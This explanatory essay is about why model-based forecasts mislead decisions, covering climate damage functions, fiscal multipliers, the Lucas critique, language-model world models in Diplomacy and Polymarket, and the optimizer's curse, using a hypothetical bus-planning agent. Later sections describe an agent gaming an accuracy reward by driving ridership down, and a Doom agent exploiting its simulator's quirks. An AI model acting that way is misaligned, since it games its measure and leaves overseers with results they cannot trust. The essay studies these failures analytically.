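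Within the fitted range, economists disagree more about the size of the damages than about the shape of the damage curve. When Barrage and Nordhaus replaced their damage function with one based on Howard and Sterner's work, which estimates a 9% loss at 3 °C, the social cost of carbon for 2020 rose to $124 a tonne. Their own function gives $66 under current policies and $50 under the model's optimal policies. With the replacement, holding warming to 2 °C also passed the cost-benefit test that it had failed under their own function.

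Other estimates of the loss are higher still. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* estimates that 3 °C of warming would reduce output in 2100 by 10% to 12%. *The macroeconomic impact of climate change*, which studies how world output has changed after swings in global temperature, estimates a 12% loss for 1 °C of warming and a social cost of carbon of $1,056.

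### "Close to useless"

Robert Pindyck of MIT thinks better estimates of the coefficient would address the wrong problem. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called integrated assessment models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers can get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing inputs such as the discount rate, and that two relationships inside the models would remain largely unknown even if modellers agreed on those inputs.

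One is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Pindyck used a simple formula for it:

λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

Here λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks, such as melting ice that leaves a darker surface to absorb more sunlight, and f is the strength of those feedbacks. If λ₀ is about 1.2 °C, the usual figure, an f of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.7 gives 4 °C and 0.8 gives 6 °C. Modest uncertainty about f therefore leads to large uncertainty about warming, especially at the top end. This part of the argument has weakened since 2013. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4 °C.

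The damage function is the other assumption, and Pindyck saw no science that could narrow its range. No economic theory gives its shape. Studies of past weather cover short periods and small fluctuations, so they cannot be used to work out the effects of decades at 5 °C of warming. Modellers pick coefficients that produce losses of a few percent at moderate warming because that is the common view, which comes partly from the models themselves. Nordhaus, for example, had supported his figures with an IPCC statement that 4 °C of warming might reduce output by 1% to 5%, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of several such models.

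Pindyck also questioned whether warming lowers the level of output, as DICE assumes, or its growth rate. If warming cut annual growth from 2.0% to 1.9%, output after a century would be about 9% lower, and the gap would keep widening.

Pindyck's most important objection concerns catastrophe. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely climate outcomes do too little damage to justify drastic cuts in emissions. The case for such cuts rests on the small chance of an enormous loss, and a curve fitted to small losses gives no information about such a loss. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) sketched a replacement in which experts would state directly how likely they think various disasters are. In his example, output falls by 10% with a probability of 0.2, by 30% with a probability of 0.1 and by 50% with a probability of 0.05. The expected loss is 7.5% of output,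 and a third of it comes from the 50% fall, the least likely of the three.

Experts would then estimate how far emissions must fall to remove those risks. Dividing the present value of avoiding the disasters by the tonnes of emissions cut gives a rough social cost of carbon. Pindyck compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, and did not want governments to wait for better knowledge. He thought the official US figure of the time was a reasonable place to start a carbon tax.

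### The case for keeping the models

In the same article, Pindyck anticipated objections and named Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant as economists who might find him too harsh. They could say that every model simplifies, and that a problem with this many interacting parts especially needs a model. They could add that if governments stop using models, they will turn to experts, who have models in their heads, and that a written model at least lets other people see the assumptions.

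A written model also keeps the assumptions consistent. DICE uses one path of economic growth to calculate both how rich future people will be and how much they will emit. Someone who estimated the two separately could assume fast growth when discounting the harm and slow growth when predicting the emissions, without noticing. Barrage and Nordhaus add that a simple model can be useful without copying the world in detail, because it can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later.

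Barrage and Nordhaus also found that their social cost of carbon was close to those from several other models once all used similar discount rates, and they treat this as support for their model. Pindyck had used nearly the same observation to criticise such models, arguing that if the discount rate settles most of the answer, the rest of the model hardly matters. On either reading, the agreement gives little support to the damage function, because models that draw on overlapping studies can share the same mistake.

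Some modellers handle uncertainty in the damage function by giving its coefficients probability distributions, running the model thousands of times with random draws, and reporting the spread of results. Pindyck answered that nobody knows the right distributions either. He had tried three plausible distributions for future warming, with the same mean and variance, and they gave very different values for what society should pay to avoid it. Random draws of the coefficients also don't change the exponent, so we can't learn from runs with an exponent of 2 what an exponent of 3 would have given.

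Pindyck's description of damage functions as made up is fair for the 2023 version at 6 °C but too strong at 3 °C, where most of the estimated loss comes from published research. His own method has the same problem, since doubling the probability of the worst disaster from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 2.5 percentage points to the expected loss, and no data can show which probability is right. Its advantage is brevity, because a reader can see and dispute three probabilities more easily than a system of equations.

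The defenders have the stronger argument about hidden assumptions, because Nordhaus publishes his exponent and anyone can recalculate the loss at 6 °C with a different one. But the DICE result is still a conditional estimate rather than a measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does $66 of harm if damage follows Nordhaus's curve and the other assumptions hold. Pindyck complains that policymakers hear only the $66. Even he considers the models good for teaching, so the two sides disagree mainly about how governments may use the number.

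### One country's data

Statistical studies of past weather and economic growth can replace some of that judgement with evidence. One of the most ambitious is *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. They used four decades of records from some 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth, then applied the estimates to climate projections. They projected that income would be 19% lower by the middle of the century than in a world without further climate change, with a range of 11% to 29%. With high emissions, the projected loss for 2100 was 62%, about three times earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

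The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, soon based an update of its damage estimates on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Banks use the scenarios the network publishes to test their exposure to climate change.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang had re-run the analysis with countries removed from the data and found that Uzbekistan had an outsized effect. Its economic figures for 1995 to 1999 were wrong. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23% (Woodward and Ballard, 2025, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*).

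The other critic, Christof Schötz, objected to how the study measured its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to have hot years and recessions together, so the 1,600 regions provide much less evidence than 1,600 independent ones would. An analysis that treats them as independent will report an uncertainty range that is too narrow.

The Potsdam researchers accepted most of this and posted a revised analysis the same month, which lowered the mid-century loss from 19% to 17%, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the paper was withdrawn on 3 December 2025. *Retraction Note* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2025) reports that the range for the mid-century loss widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, and that the probability of high and low emissions leading to distinguishable damage by 2050 fell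 from 99% to 90%.

The small change from 19% to 17% offers limited reassurance because the researchers changed the method as well as correcting the Uzbek figures. They added statistical controls for changes of data source and for more complicated trends over time, so the new estimate does not show what the original method would have found with correct data. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) maintained that the main conclusions, including that damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy, still agree with the wider literature.

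Pielke (2025) points out in *Too Big to Fail* that once the Uzbek data are corrected, the estimated damage is not statistically different from zero at any point this century. That is a serious weakness in the study, but it isn't evidence that the damage is zero, because an estimate this uncertain is compatible with both no loss and a very large one.

Little data constrained the curve in DICE. Kotz and colleagues had a great deal of data, but their headline figure still depended on five years of records from one country. Their paper had passed peer review, and nearly 16 months went by before the critiques appeared. Outsiders found the fault because they could get the data and rerun the analysis without part of it.

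### The multiplier that forecasters got wrong

An assumption can also be well supported in normal times and fail when conditions change. After the 2008 financial crisis, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits. To predict the effect on growth, forecasters needed a fiscal multiplier, the change in national output for each unit change in government spending or taxes. With a multiplier of 0.5, cutting the deficit by 1% of national output lowers output by 0.5%.

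Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested that assumption in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). Forecasters rarely published the multipliers they used, so Blanchard and Leigh inferred the mistake from the forecasts. For 26 European economies, they took the growth that the IMF had forecast in spring 2010 for 2010 and 2011 and compared it with what happened:

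growth forecast error = α + β × planned deficit reduction

The error is actual growth minus forecast growth. If forecasters had used the right multiplier on average, β would be zero, because countries planning large cuts would be no more likely than others to grow less than forecast. Blanchard and Leigh found a β of about −1.1, which means that for every extra 1% of output by which a government planned to reduce its deficit, growth was about 1.1 percentage points below the forecast.

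Other evidence suggested that forecasters had been assuming multipliers of about 0.5, so the true figure was apparently around 1.6. The IMF had given a range of 0.9 to 1.7 in October 2012. A government that cut its deficit by 3% of output would have expected to lose 1.5% of output but, at a multiplier of 1.6, would have lost 4.8%. The forecasters had reason to use 0.5, since it fitted earlier decades, when central banks could usually soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but by 2010 rates were already close to zero.

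The *Financial Times* reported in 2012 that an early version of the result depended on including Greece and Germany and on the choice of years. The European Commission argued that the countries making the deepest cuts were also those whose borrowing costs were rising sharply, so the debt crisis might explain their poor growth. Blanchard and Leigh replied in the 2013 paper by dropping unusual countries and adding measures of debt, banking trouble and borrowing costs, and the relationship still held. It was weaker in later forecasts, perhaps because forecasters had learned or because multipliers had fallen.

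The regression covers only 26 countries and one crisis, so it cannot estimate the multiplier precisely, and Blanchard and Leigh warned that it did not settle whether governments should have cut their deficits. But it is good evidence that the forecasts shared an error, which averaging more forecasts would not have removed.

### Assumptions nobody can check

Two years of growth figures were enough to show that the multiplier was wrong. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer argued that many assumptions in macroeconomic models are never tested this way. He focused on the identification problem, which arises when several explanations fit the same data equally well.

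The simplest case is a market. Each year's data contain one price and one quantity, at the point where supply meets demand. If both rise, demand may have grown a lot, or it may have grown a little while supply shrank. To work out how buyers respond to prices, an economist needs an assumption from outside the data, for example that a drought affected only supply.

Larger models need many more outside assumptions. Suppose n variables all influence each other in straight-line relationships, and each has its own random shock, unrelated to the other shocks. The model then has n(n − 1) slopes and n shock sizes to find, or n² unknowns. The data supply only n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which measure how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Outside assumptions have to make up the difference, which is n(n − 1)/2. A market with one price and one quantity needs one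 such assumption, and a model with seven variables needs 21.

Romer called such assumptions facts with unknown truth value. He accepted that economists cannot do without them, but objected to how modellers hide them. Some derive an assumption from a theory that is itself an assumption. Others start with such narrow beliefs about a parameter that the data can barely change the estimate, which then looks like a finding. Blanchard, writing the same year, was milder and considered the standard models seriously flawed but worth improving. Neither position lets an outsider tell from the estimate alone how much of it came from the data.

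### What this means for an agent's forecast

The bus agent's figure of 300,000 lost trips has the same weakness. A language model will readily forecast passenger numbers for a cut far larger than any in its records, and may word that forecast just like one for a familiar cut. Asking it 100 times and reporting the spread does not solve this, for the reason Pindyck gave about random draws. The answers all depend on the relationship the model has learned, so they can agree closely even when that relationship is wrong. People may trust the figure more because a machine produced it. Pindyck recalls that computer models in the 1970s gave scientific authority to predictions that the world would soon run out of resources, although the models' equations were simple and made little economic sense.

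A reviewer can trace the curve of a trained network, which has no exponent to change, by asking for forecasts of many cuts, from tiny to drastic, plotting them, and marking where the city's records end. If the proposed cut lies beyond that mark, the shape of the curve there is an assumption, and the agent should also report the result under other shapes. For the bus plan, the agent would report a range from a gain of $3.5 million to a loss of $0.5 million instead of a single figure of $2.5 million. If the agent relies on documents or data sets, the reviewer can withhold them one at a time, as Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang did with countries, to see whether the forecast depends on one of them.

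The city can also collect the missing evidence by making a smaller cut first. A cut two-thirds the size of the plan would lose about 67,000, 133,000 or 267,000 trips, depending on which rule is right. Even the largest loss would be worth $1.3 million, less than the savings of roughly $2.7 million. The three outcomes differ enough to give a useful indication of which rule to trust before the city cuts the rest. An agent about to delete a database cannot run a trial like this. If its forecast depends on an untested rule, its plan should be acceptable under every rule consistent with the evidence.

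## Predicting other people's reactions over many steps

A trial cut shows the effect of the full cut only if passengers respond to both in the same way. Passengers who expect the routes back in a few months will walk to another stop or ask a colleague for a lift. If the city closes the routes for good, some will buy cars and then also drive where buses still run. Suppose the bus agent is right that passengers will stop making 300,000 trips on the closed routes, but 2,000 of them buy cars and each makes 300 fewer trips a year on the remaining routes. The city then loses 900,000 trips in total, which again turns the gain into a loss of $0.5 million.

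The city's records contain no sign of this, because no earlier cut gave anyone a reason to buy a car. A trial may not reveal it either if passengers know it is a trial.

### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem with inflation and unemployment. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when prices were rising quickly, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Many economists came to think that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the pattern would no longer hold once a government tried to use it. Here the policy itself changes the relationship, whereas the fiscal multiplier of 0.5 failed because conditions around the policy had changed.

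Lucas's explanation starts with a business that sees the price of its own product rise. If customers want more of that product, the business should expand. If all prices are rising together, it gains nothing by expanding. The business can't yet tell which is happening, so it expands a little. Across the whole economy this gives

output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly businesses respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their product, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise they attribute to their own market. When output is above normal, unemployment is usually below normal.

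Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal. A statistician with decades of such data will correctly estimate that, over those decades, each extra point of inflation went with an extra 0.5% of output. The government then raises inflation to 4% permanently. Once businesses expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal, so the country has higher inflation but no extra jobs. If the government also makes inflation more erratic, businesses learn that most price rises are part of general inflation, which lowers θ and shrinks the response of output even to surprise inflation.

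Lucas accepted that the forecasting models of the time predicted the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the equations and correcting for recent errors. But the models' short-term accuracy was not evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy, because the people in the data had been responding to the old one.

A wrong assumption about what people expect can cause a large error in predicting how they will react. Lucas examined a tax credit for businesses that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had analysed it as if businesses believed every change in the credit to be permanent, but a business that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect on investment about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected a more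 realistic treatment of delays to reduce the ratio.

### How much the critique has mattered

For two decades, economists cited Lucas's 1976 paper far more often than they tested its argument. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, used a large citation index to collect the articles that cited the paper, and found virtually no evidence in them that the critique mattered empirically.

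A possible reason is that most policy changes are small. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) simulated an economy in which people look ahead, so the Lucas critique was true by construction. The simulated central bank changed its behaviour about as much as economists estimate the Federal Reserve had. Rudebusch then fitted a model that ignored expectations to the simulated data, and its equations changed little.

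Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual stability tests were likely to miss a shift in a model's equations after a policy change. Those tests assume that the random errors in the equations are equally large before and after the change. But the Federal Reserve's tougher stance on inflation in the early 1980s coincided with a calmer economy, which made the errors smaller and hid the shift. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found the shift in both simulated and actual US data.

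The early 1980s also provide the best evidence on the Phillips curve itself. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, unemployment rose, and inflation fell fast. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) starts from a standard estimate in which inflation fell by 0.67 points for each point of unemployment above its normal level between 1960 and 1983, but by only 0.03 points between 2000 and early 2019. The paper then compares US states. Because the states share a central bank, a change in what people expect of it affects them all and drops out of the comparison. On this measure, unemployment had only a small effect on inflation even in the early 1980s, and that effect fell by only half after 1990. Long-run inflation expectations fell by about 4 percentage points from 1981 to 1986, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in underlying inflation.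 Anyone who attributed the national pattern to unemployment alone would have overestimated its effect, because much of the fall in inflation came from the change in expectations.

Estrella and Fuhrer found in 1999 that some models that include expectations may be less stable across policy changes than the simpler models they were meant to replace. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) avoid choosing a detailed model by combining the measured effects of several past policy surprises, including news about future policy, to imitate the policy path that a new rule would lead people to expect. The method works if people respond only to that expected path and if doubling a policy change doubles its effect. With two published series of interest-rate surprises, McKay and Wolf could closely imitate several alternative rules, though not a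 fixed interest rate. They warn that the method is less suited to lasting changes, such as a new inflation target.

The critique therefore matters little for adjustments that people regard as normal, but a great deal for changes that break with what they are used to. A bus agent can use old data to predict the effect of moving a departure by five minutes, but the same data is less reliable for predicting the effect of permanent route closures. Lucas thought that even large changes could become predictable if policymakers took citizens "into their confidence" by announcing a rule and following it. If the city closes routes one by one without saying where it will stop, passengers have to guess what it will do next, and the agent has to predict their guesses.

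### Can language models anticipate other people?

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, whose Diplomacy planning experiment appeared earlier, also measures how well language models predict situations that other people help to shape. It splits the forecast into two parts:

P(outcome | own action) = Σ P(others' actions | own action) × P(outcome | all actions)

The sum runs over everything the others might do, and every probability also depends on the history so far. The first factor requires knowing how people behave, and the second requires knowing how the world responds once everyone has acted. Lucas's objection concerns the first factor, which models often estimate from behaviour under an old policy.

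The experiments used two sets of records. One covers 21,832 seven-player games of Diplomacy between people who could not exchange messages. Players write their orders in secret, and the rules then determine the next board position. The other covers 79 million orders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and a share's price can be read as the event's probability. In the Polymarket task, the model predicts whether the price will be lower, unchanged or higher an hour later. Each task has one version in which the model receives every recorded action in the period it has to predict, and another in which it receives only the agent's own actions.

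The team trained small open Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each world. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna with instructions alone, at a low reasoning setting, so the results may understate their ability.

| Model | Diplomacy, all orders known | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, all orders known | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
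| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, instructions only | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Assume nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The Diplomacy figures count a prediction as correct only if the whole board is correct. Accuracy is lowest in movement phases, when armies and fleets from different countries collide. In these phases, Qwen3-8B's accuracy falls from 30.8% to 1.8%, slightly below the 1.9% from a baseline that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves every other country's units in place.

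Larger models barely helped. Given only the agent's orders, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 20% and 21%. More training data improved the models' ability to apply the rules much more than their ability to predict the other players. Raising the number of training examples for Qwen3-1.7B from 5,000 to 320,000 increased its accuracy from 48.9% to 88.4% when it was given all orders, but from 16.2% to 25.4% when it was given only the agent's. Longer histories also helped little. In separate games where players could negotiate, showing a trained model the agent's messages did not improve its predictions of the board.

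Part of this gap is unavoidable. Six opponents with several units each can produce an enormous number of boards, so even someone who understood the other players very well would rarely predict the exact one. DipNet, a program trained on far more human games, predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders correctly, but the resulting board was entirely right in only 0.1% of movement phases. Even when boards are compared one unit at a time, which is more lenient, Qwen3-8B scores only 84.3% without the others' orders, while copying the old board scores 81.5%. A useful forecast would give several likely reactions with probabilities instead of a single board.

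On Polymarket the loss is smaller, possibly because the agent's own order moves the price. Knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only about one point when the agent placed a large order, but by about 22 points when the agent did nothing. The outcome of doing nothing can therefore be harder to predict than the results of the agent's plan.

### Actions nobody took

To choose between plans, an agent has to predict the results of actions that aren't in any record. These predictions can be checked in the game Diplomacy, because software can apply the rules to any set of orders. The researchers took 504 movement phases and replaced one player's orders, for example with random legal ones or with an instruction for every unit to stay put, while keeping the other players' orders the same.

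When the new orders led to exactly the same board as the old ones, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of cases if it could not see the other players' orders, and in 29.4% if it could. Without those orders, the model has to guess them for each forecast, and its guesses may change each time. The comparison then mixes the effect of the agent's choice with differences between the guesses. GPT-6-Sol predicted a false difference more often with the other players' orders (83.3%) than without them (40.4%), partly because its answers to identical prompts varied. It gave consistent answers in only 3 of 17 groups of repeated prompts.

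An evaluator can remove this noise by using the same imagined opponents for both forecasts. This is valid in Diplomacy because nobody sees the agent's orders before writing their own. It would be wrong for the bus plan because passengers see the cut, and holding their behaviour fixed is the mistake Lucas described.

The Polymarket results also fit Lucas's distinction between forecasting and evaluating a policy. The trained Qwen3 models forecast prices better than the GPT-6 models. But when the researchers reversed the agent's orders, turning purchases into sales, the Qwen3 models moved their forecasts in the expected direction only about 52% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-6-Sol and 94% for GPT-6-Luna. This is weaker evidence than the Diplomacy test because the expected direction came from average price movements after past orders, which do not prove that the orders caused the movements.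 Still, it suggests that a good forecasting record alone is not enough reason to choose a world model.

### How errors build up

Passengers who buy cars do so over months, so the agent also has to forecast many steps ahead. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right at all 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. At 99%, the single-step accuracy that Li and colleagues report for simple text-based worlds, the chance is 82%.

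Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few rollouts, more of the other rollouts are error-free. A model that is wrong at every step of one rollout in 20 and never wrong in the others is right 95% of the time at each step, and 95% of its rollouts contain no errors. If difficult steps come together, average accuracy can greatly overstate the chance of getting them all right. Qwen3-8B's 65.1% accuracy in Diplomacy combines 30.8% in movement phases with 100% in the simpler phases between them. Squaring the average gives a 42% chance of getting two phases in a row right, but the same calculation for two movement phases gives about 9%.

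These figures treat any error as a failure. For quantities such as passenger numbers, what matters is whether an early error grows:

next error = k × current error + new error

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by k, and the model then adds a new error of 100 trips, always in the same direction. After ten steps, the total error is about 200 trips if k is 0.5, 1,000 if k is 1, and 2,600 if k is 1.2. k is low in systems that correct themselves, such as a timetable that starts afresh each morning and wipes out the previous day's delays. It is above 1 when changes reinforce themselves, as when a loss of passengers leads to bus cuts that drive away more passengers. The model itself can also make the error grow, because a wrong prediction may leave it predicting from a situation unlike any in its training data.

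In five-step Diplomacy rollouts, errors built up even when the model knew every player's orders. Qwen3-8B got the fifth board entirely right 68.8% of the time when given the true previous board, but 13.2% of the time when it worked from its own predictions. Without the other players' orders, the figures were 22.4% and zero. Small differences between models also widened. On the unit-by-unit score, GPT-6-Sol trailed Qwen3-8B by 1.5 points when both saw the true board and all the orders, and by 10.7 points after five steps of working from their own predictions.

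Sometimes the agent can skip the intermediate steps. On Polymarket, the trained models predicted the direction of the price over 24 hours slightly better in one jump than in 24 hourly steps, even though the hourly version received updates on trading. The GPT-6 models did better with hourly steps. No model had a smaller price error than simply assuming the price would not move.

A web agent can discard its earlier prediction errors each time it sees the real page, but the bus agent doesn't see the passenger figures until people have already bought their cars.

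### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If the city publishes a forecast that a route will probably close, passengers may buy cars early and make the closure more likely. If it warns that the 8:15 bus will be full, some people will take the 8:30, and the 8:15 will have empty seats. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Accuracy is a poor measure of either forecast, because the first may help cause the closure it predicts and the second was useful even though it turned out wrong.

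An agent's forecast can have this effect even if nobody else reads it, because the agent acts on it. Suppose the bus agent forecasts next year's trips on a route and schedules buses to match. Passengers respond to the number of buses, so that

actual trips = a + b × forecast trips

where b measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. A forecast comes true if it equals a / (1 − b). With a = 50,000 and b = 0.5, that is 100,000 trips. If the agent mistakenly forecasts 60,000, it cuts the service and 80,000 trips follow. If it then uses each year's result as the next forecast, the totals rise to 90,000 and 95,000, and the mistake gradually disappears.

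Suppose that, around this level of service, passengers react more strongly, with a = −20,000 and b = 1.2. A forecast of 100,000 trips would still come true. But a forecast of 90,000 produces 88,000 trips, and if the agent uses each result as its next forecast, the following two results are 85,600 and 82,720. No forecast misses by more than 4%, so the agent appears accurate even as its forecasts drive ridership down. Rewarding it for accuracy would make this worse, because a closed route always carries zero passengers and is therefore the easiest to forecast.

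The city can detect the effect by keeping service unchanged on a few randomly chosen routes, whatever the agent forecasts for them. If ridership stays steady on those routes but falls on similar ones, the agent's schedules are probably causing part of the decline.

A simulation covering several years also has to include the agent's later decisions. After losing 900,000 trips, the bus agent may find that more routes no longer cover their costs and close those too. A forecast that keeps the network fixed after the first cut omits these closures and the passengers who stop riding because they expect them. The agent could simulate its own future evaluations, but each would require simulating the ones after it. It is simpler for the city to commit to a rule, such as no further closures for three years, and have the agent evaluate the plan under that rule. If passengers believe the commitment,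 fewer will have a reason to buy a car.

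## Why the plan that scores best is usually overrated

So far the bus agent has evaluated one plan. In practice it would score many, each closing a different combination of routes, and recommend the one with the highest score. A plan can come first because it is good or because the agent happened to overestimate it. The top plan's score is therefore usually too high, even if the agent's forecasts are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

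### How large the overestimate is

Let μ stand for a plan's true value and v for its score. Plan k has the highest score, and plan m is really the best. The proof, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives it, then fits on one line:

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because no plan scores higher than k, and the second because no plan is worth more than m. If the scores are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the chosen plan's true value minus its score, averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the best plan is certain to get the highest score.

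Suppose ten plans are all worth the same, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be 1.54 too high on average. The average excess is 0.56 with two plans, 2.51 with a hundred, and 3.24 with a thousand. If the bus agent's errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-scoring of a hundred worthless plans will seem to gain about $2.5 million on average, as much as the agent forecast for cutting the routes. A reviewer can't interpret that forecast without knowing how many other plans the agent scored. The arithmetic is the same if an evaluator scores one plan in a hundred ways, with independent errors, and reports the best result.

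The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because the best one then needs less luck to score highest. For three equal plans, the overestimate averages 0.85. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54 and the best plan scores highest 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler first reported much smaller overestimates for unequal plans. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the mistake to their simulation.

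The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse inflates the estimate of the chosen plan's value but doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. An agent that must pick one of ten equal plans loses nothing by picking the one that scores highest by luck. The inflated estimate can do harm when the agent compares that plan with an option whose value it knows more accurately, such as leaving the network alone. It may then close routes for a gain that doesn't exist.

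Gelman had studied the same effect in decisions with several branches, where the overestimate from each choice raises the estimated value of the whole decision. Suppose a five-year bus plan includes a yearly choice between two equally good options, again with errors of $1 million. Taking the higher score each time overstates the plan's value by about $0.56 million a year, or $2.8 million in total.

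### Shrinking the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the evaluator expected before seeing it. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the combination is

corrected value = M + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − M)

M is the average value of plans of this kind, τ is the spread of their true values around M, and σ is the typical size of the scoring errors. Suppose plans for the bus network are worth nothing on average, and τ and σ are both $1 million. The fraction is one half, so a score of $2.5 million shrinks to $1.25 million. If σ is $2 million instead, the fraction is one fifth and the same score shrinks to $0.5 million.

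Shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged when they are all equally reliable, but it can change the decision when they are not. With τ still at $1 million, a score of $3.0 million with errors of $2 million shrinks to $0.6 million. A score of $2.0 million with errors of $0.5 million shrinks only to $1.6 million, so the second plan now ranks higher.

The correction removes the whole overestimate on average if the evaluator has the right M, τ and σ. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people who know little about the plans tend to assume too wide a spread, and so correct too little. For ten plans of equal value, the right fraction is zero, but an evaluator who assumes that τ equals σ will still overrate the winner by 0.77. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about the method, objected that the method rests on earlier estimates,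 which may be wrong.

The evaluator can get part of the missing information from the scores, whose variance should be about τ² + σ². If a hundred scores vary no more than they would from errors alone, the plans probably don't differ much. But the evaluator still has to know σ to make this comparison, and can't use the spread to detect an error that raises every score equally, such as a baseline that overstates the cost of the present network.

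In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a version of shrinkage in simulations and at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more reliable uncertainty ranges, even when its assumptions were substantially violated. A company that runs many experiments can see how much the results usually differ, but a city closing routes permanently for the first time has no such record.

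### When the search finds the model's mistakes

The calculations so far treat errors as random noise, but a world model can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that works like this. A drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99 milligrams, then drops to zero at 100. A straight line fitted to data from all doses is almost perfectly accurate overall. An agent that uses the line to find the best dose will choose 100 milligrams. The line predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit at that dose, but the patient gets none. More data would not help, because a straight line can't fit both the rise and the drop.

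Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities, and researchers have proposed improving the match with a model that predicts who would find work where. Published estimates of the gain in employment range from 22% to 75%. In their larger test, Bastani and colleagues simulated this problem with 43 locations. Some refugees were more likely to find work, and some cities had more jobs, but no city suited some refugees better than others. No assignment could therefore raise overall employment, yet the usual method estimated gains of around 60%.

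Researchers who choose a policy from data usually use a model both to choose it and to judge it. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* in which researchers chose a policy this way and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers judged the policy with the same kind of model that had produced it, and in 35 with exactly the same model. An agent that scores its own plans also judges them with the model it used to choose them, as the researchers did in those 35 papers.

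Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with an agent in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 rounds of a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which the player tries to survive monsters' fireballs. A neural network learned from the recordings to predict what would happen next, and an agent then trained entirely in the network's simulation. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made their fireballs vanish. Neither trick worked in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

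Ha and Schmidhuber controlled how random the simulator's predictions were with a setting called the temperature. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and measured how many time steps it survived, up to a limit of about 2,100.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
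| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |

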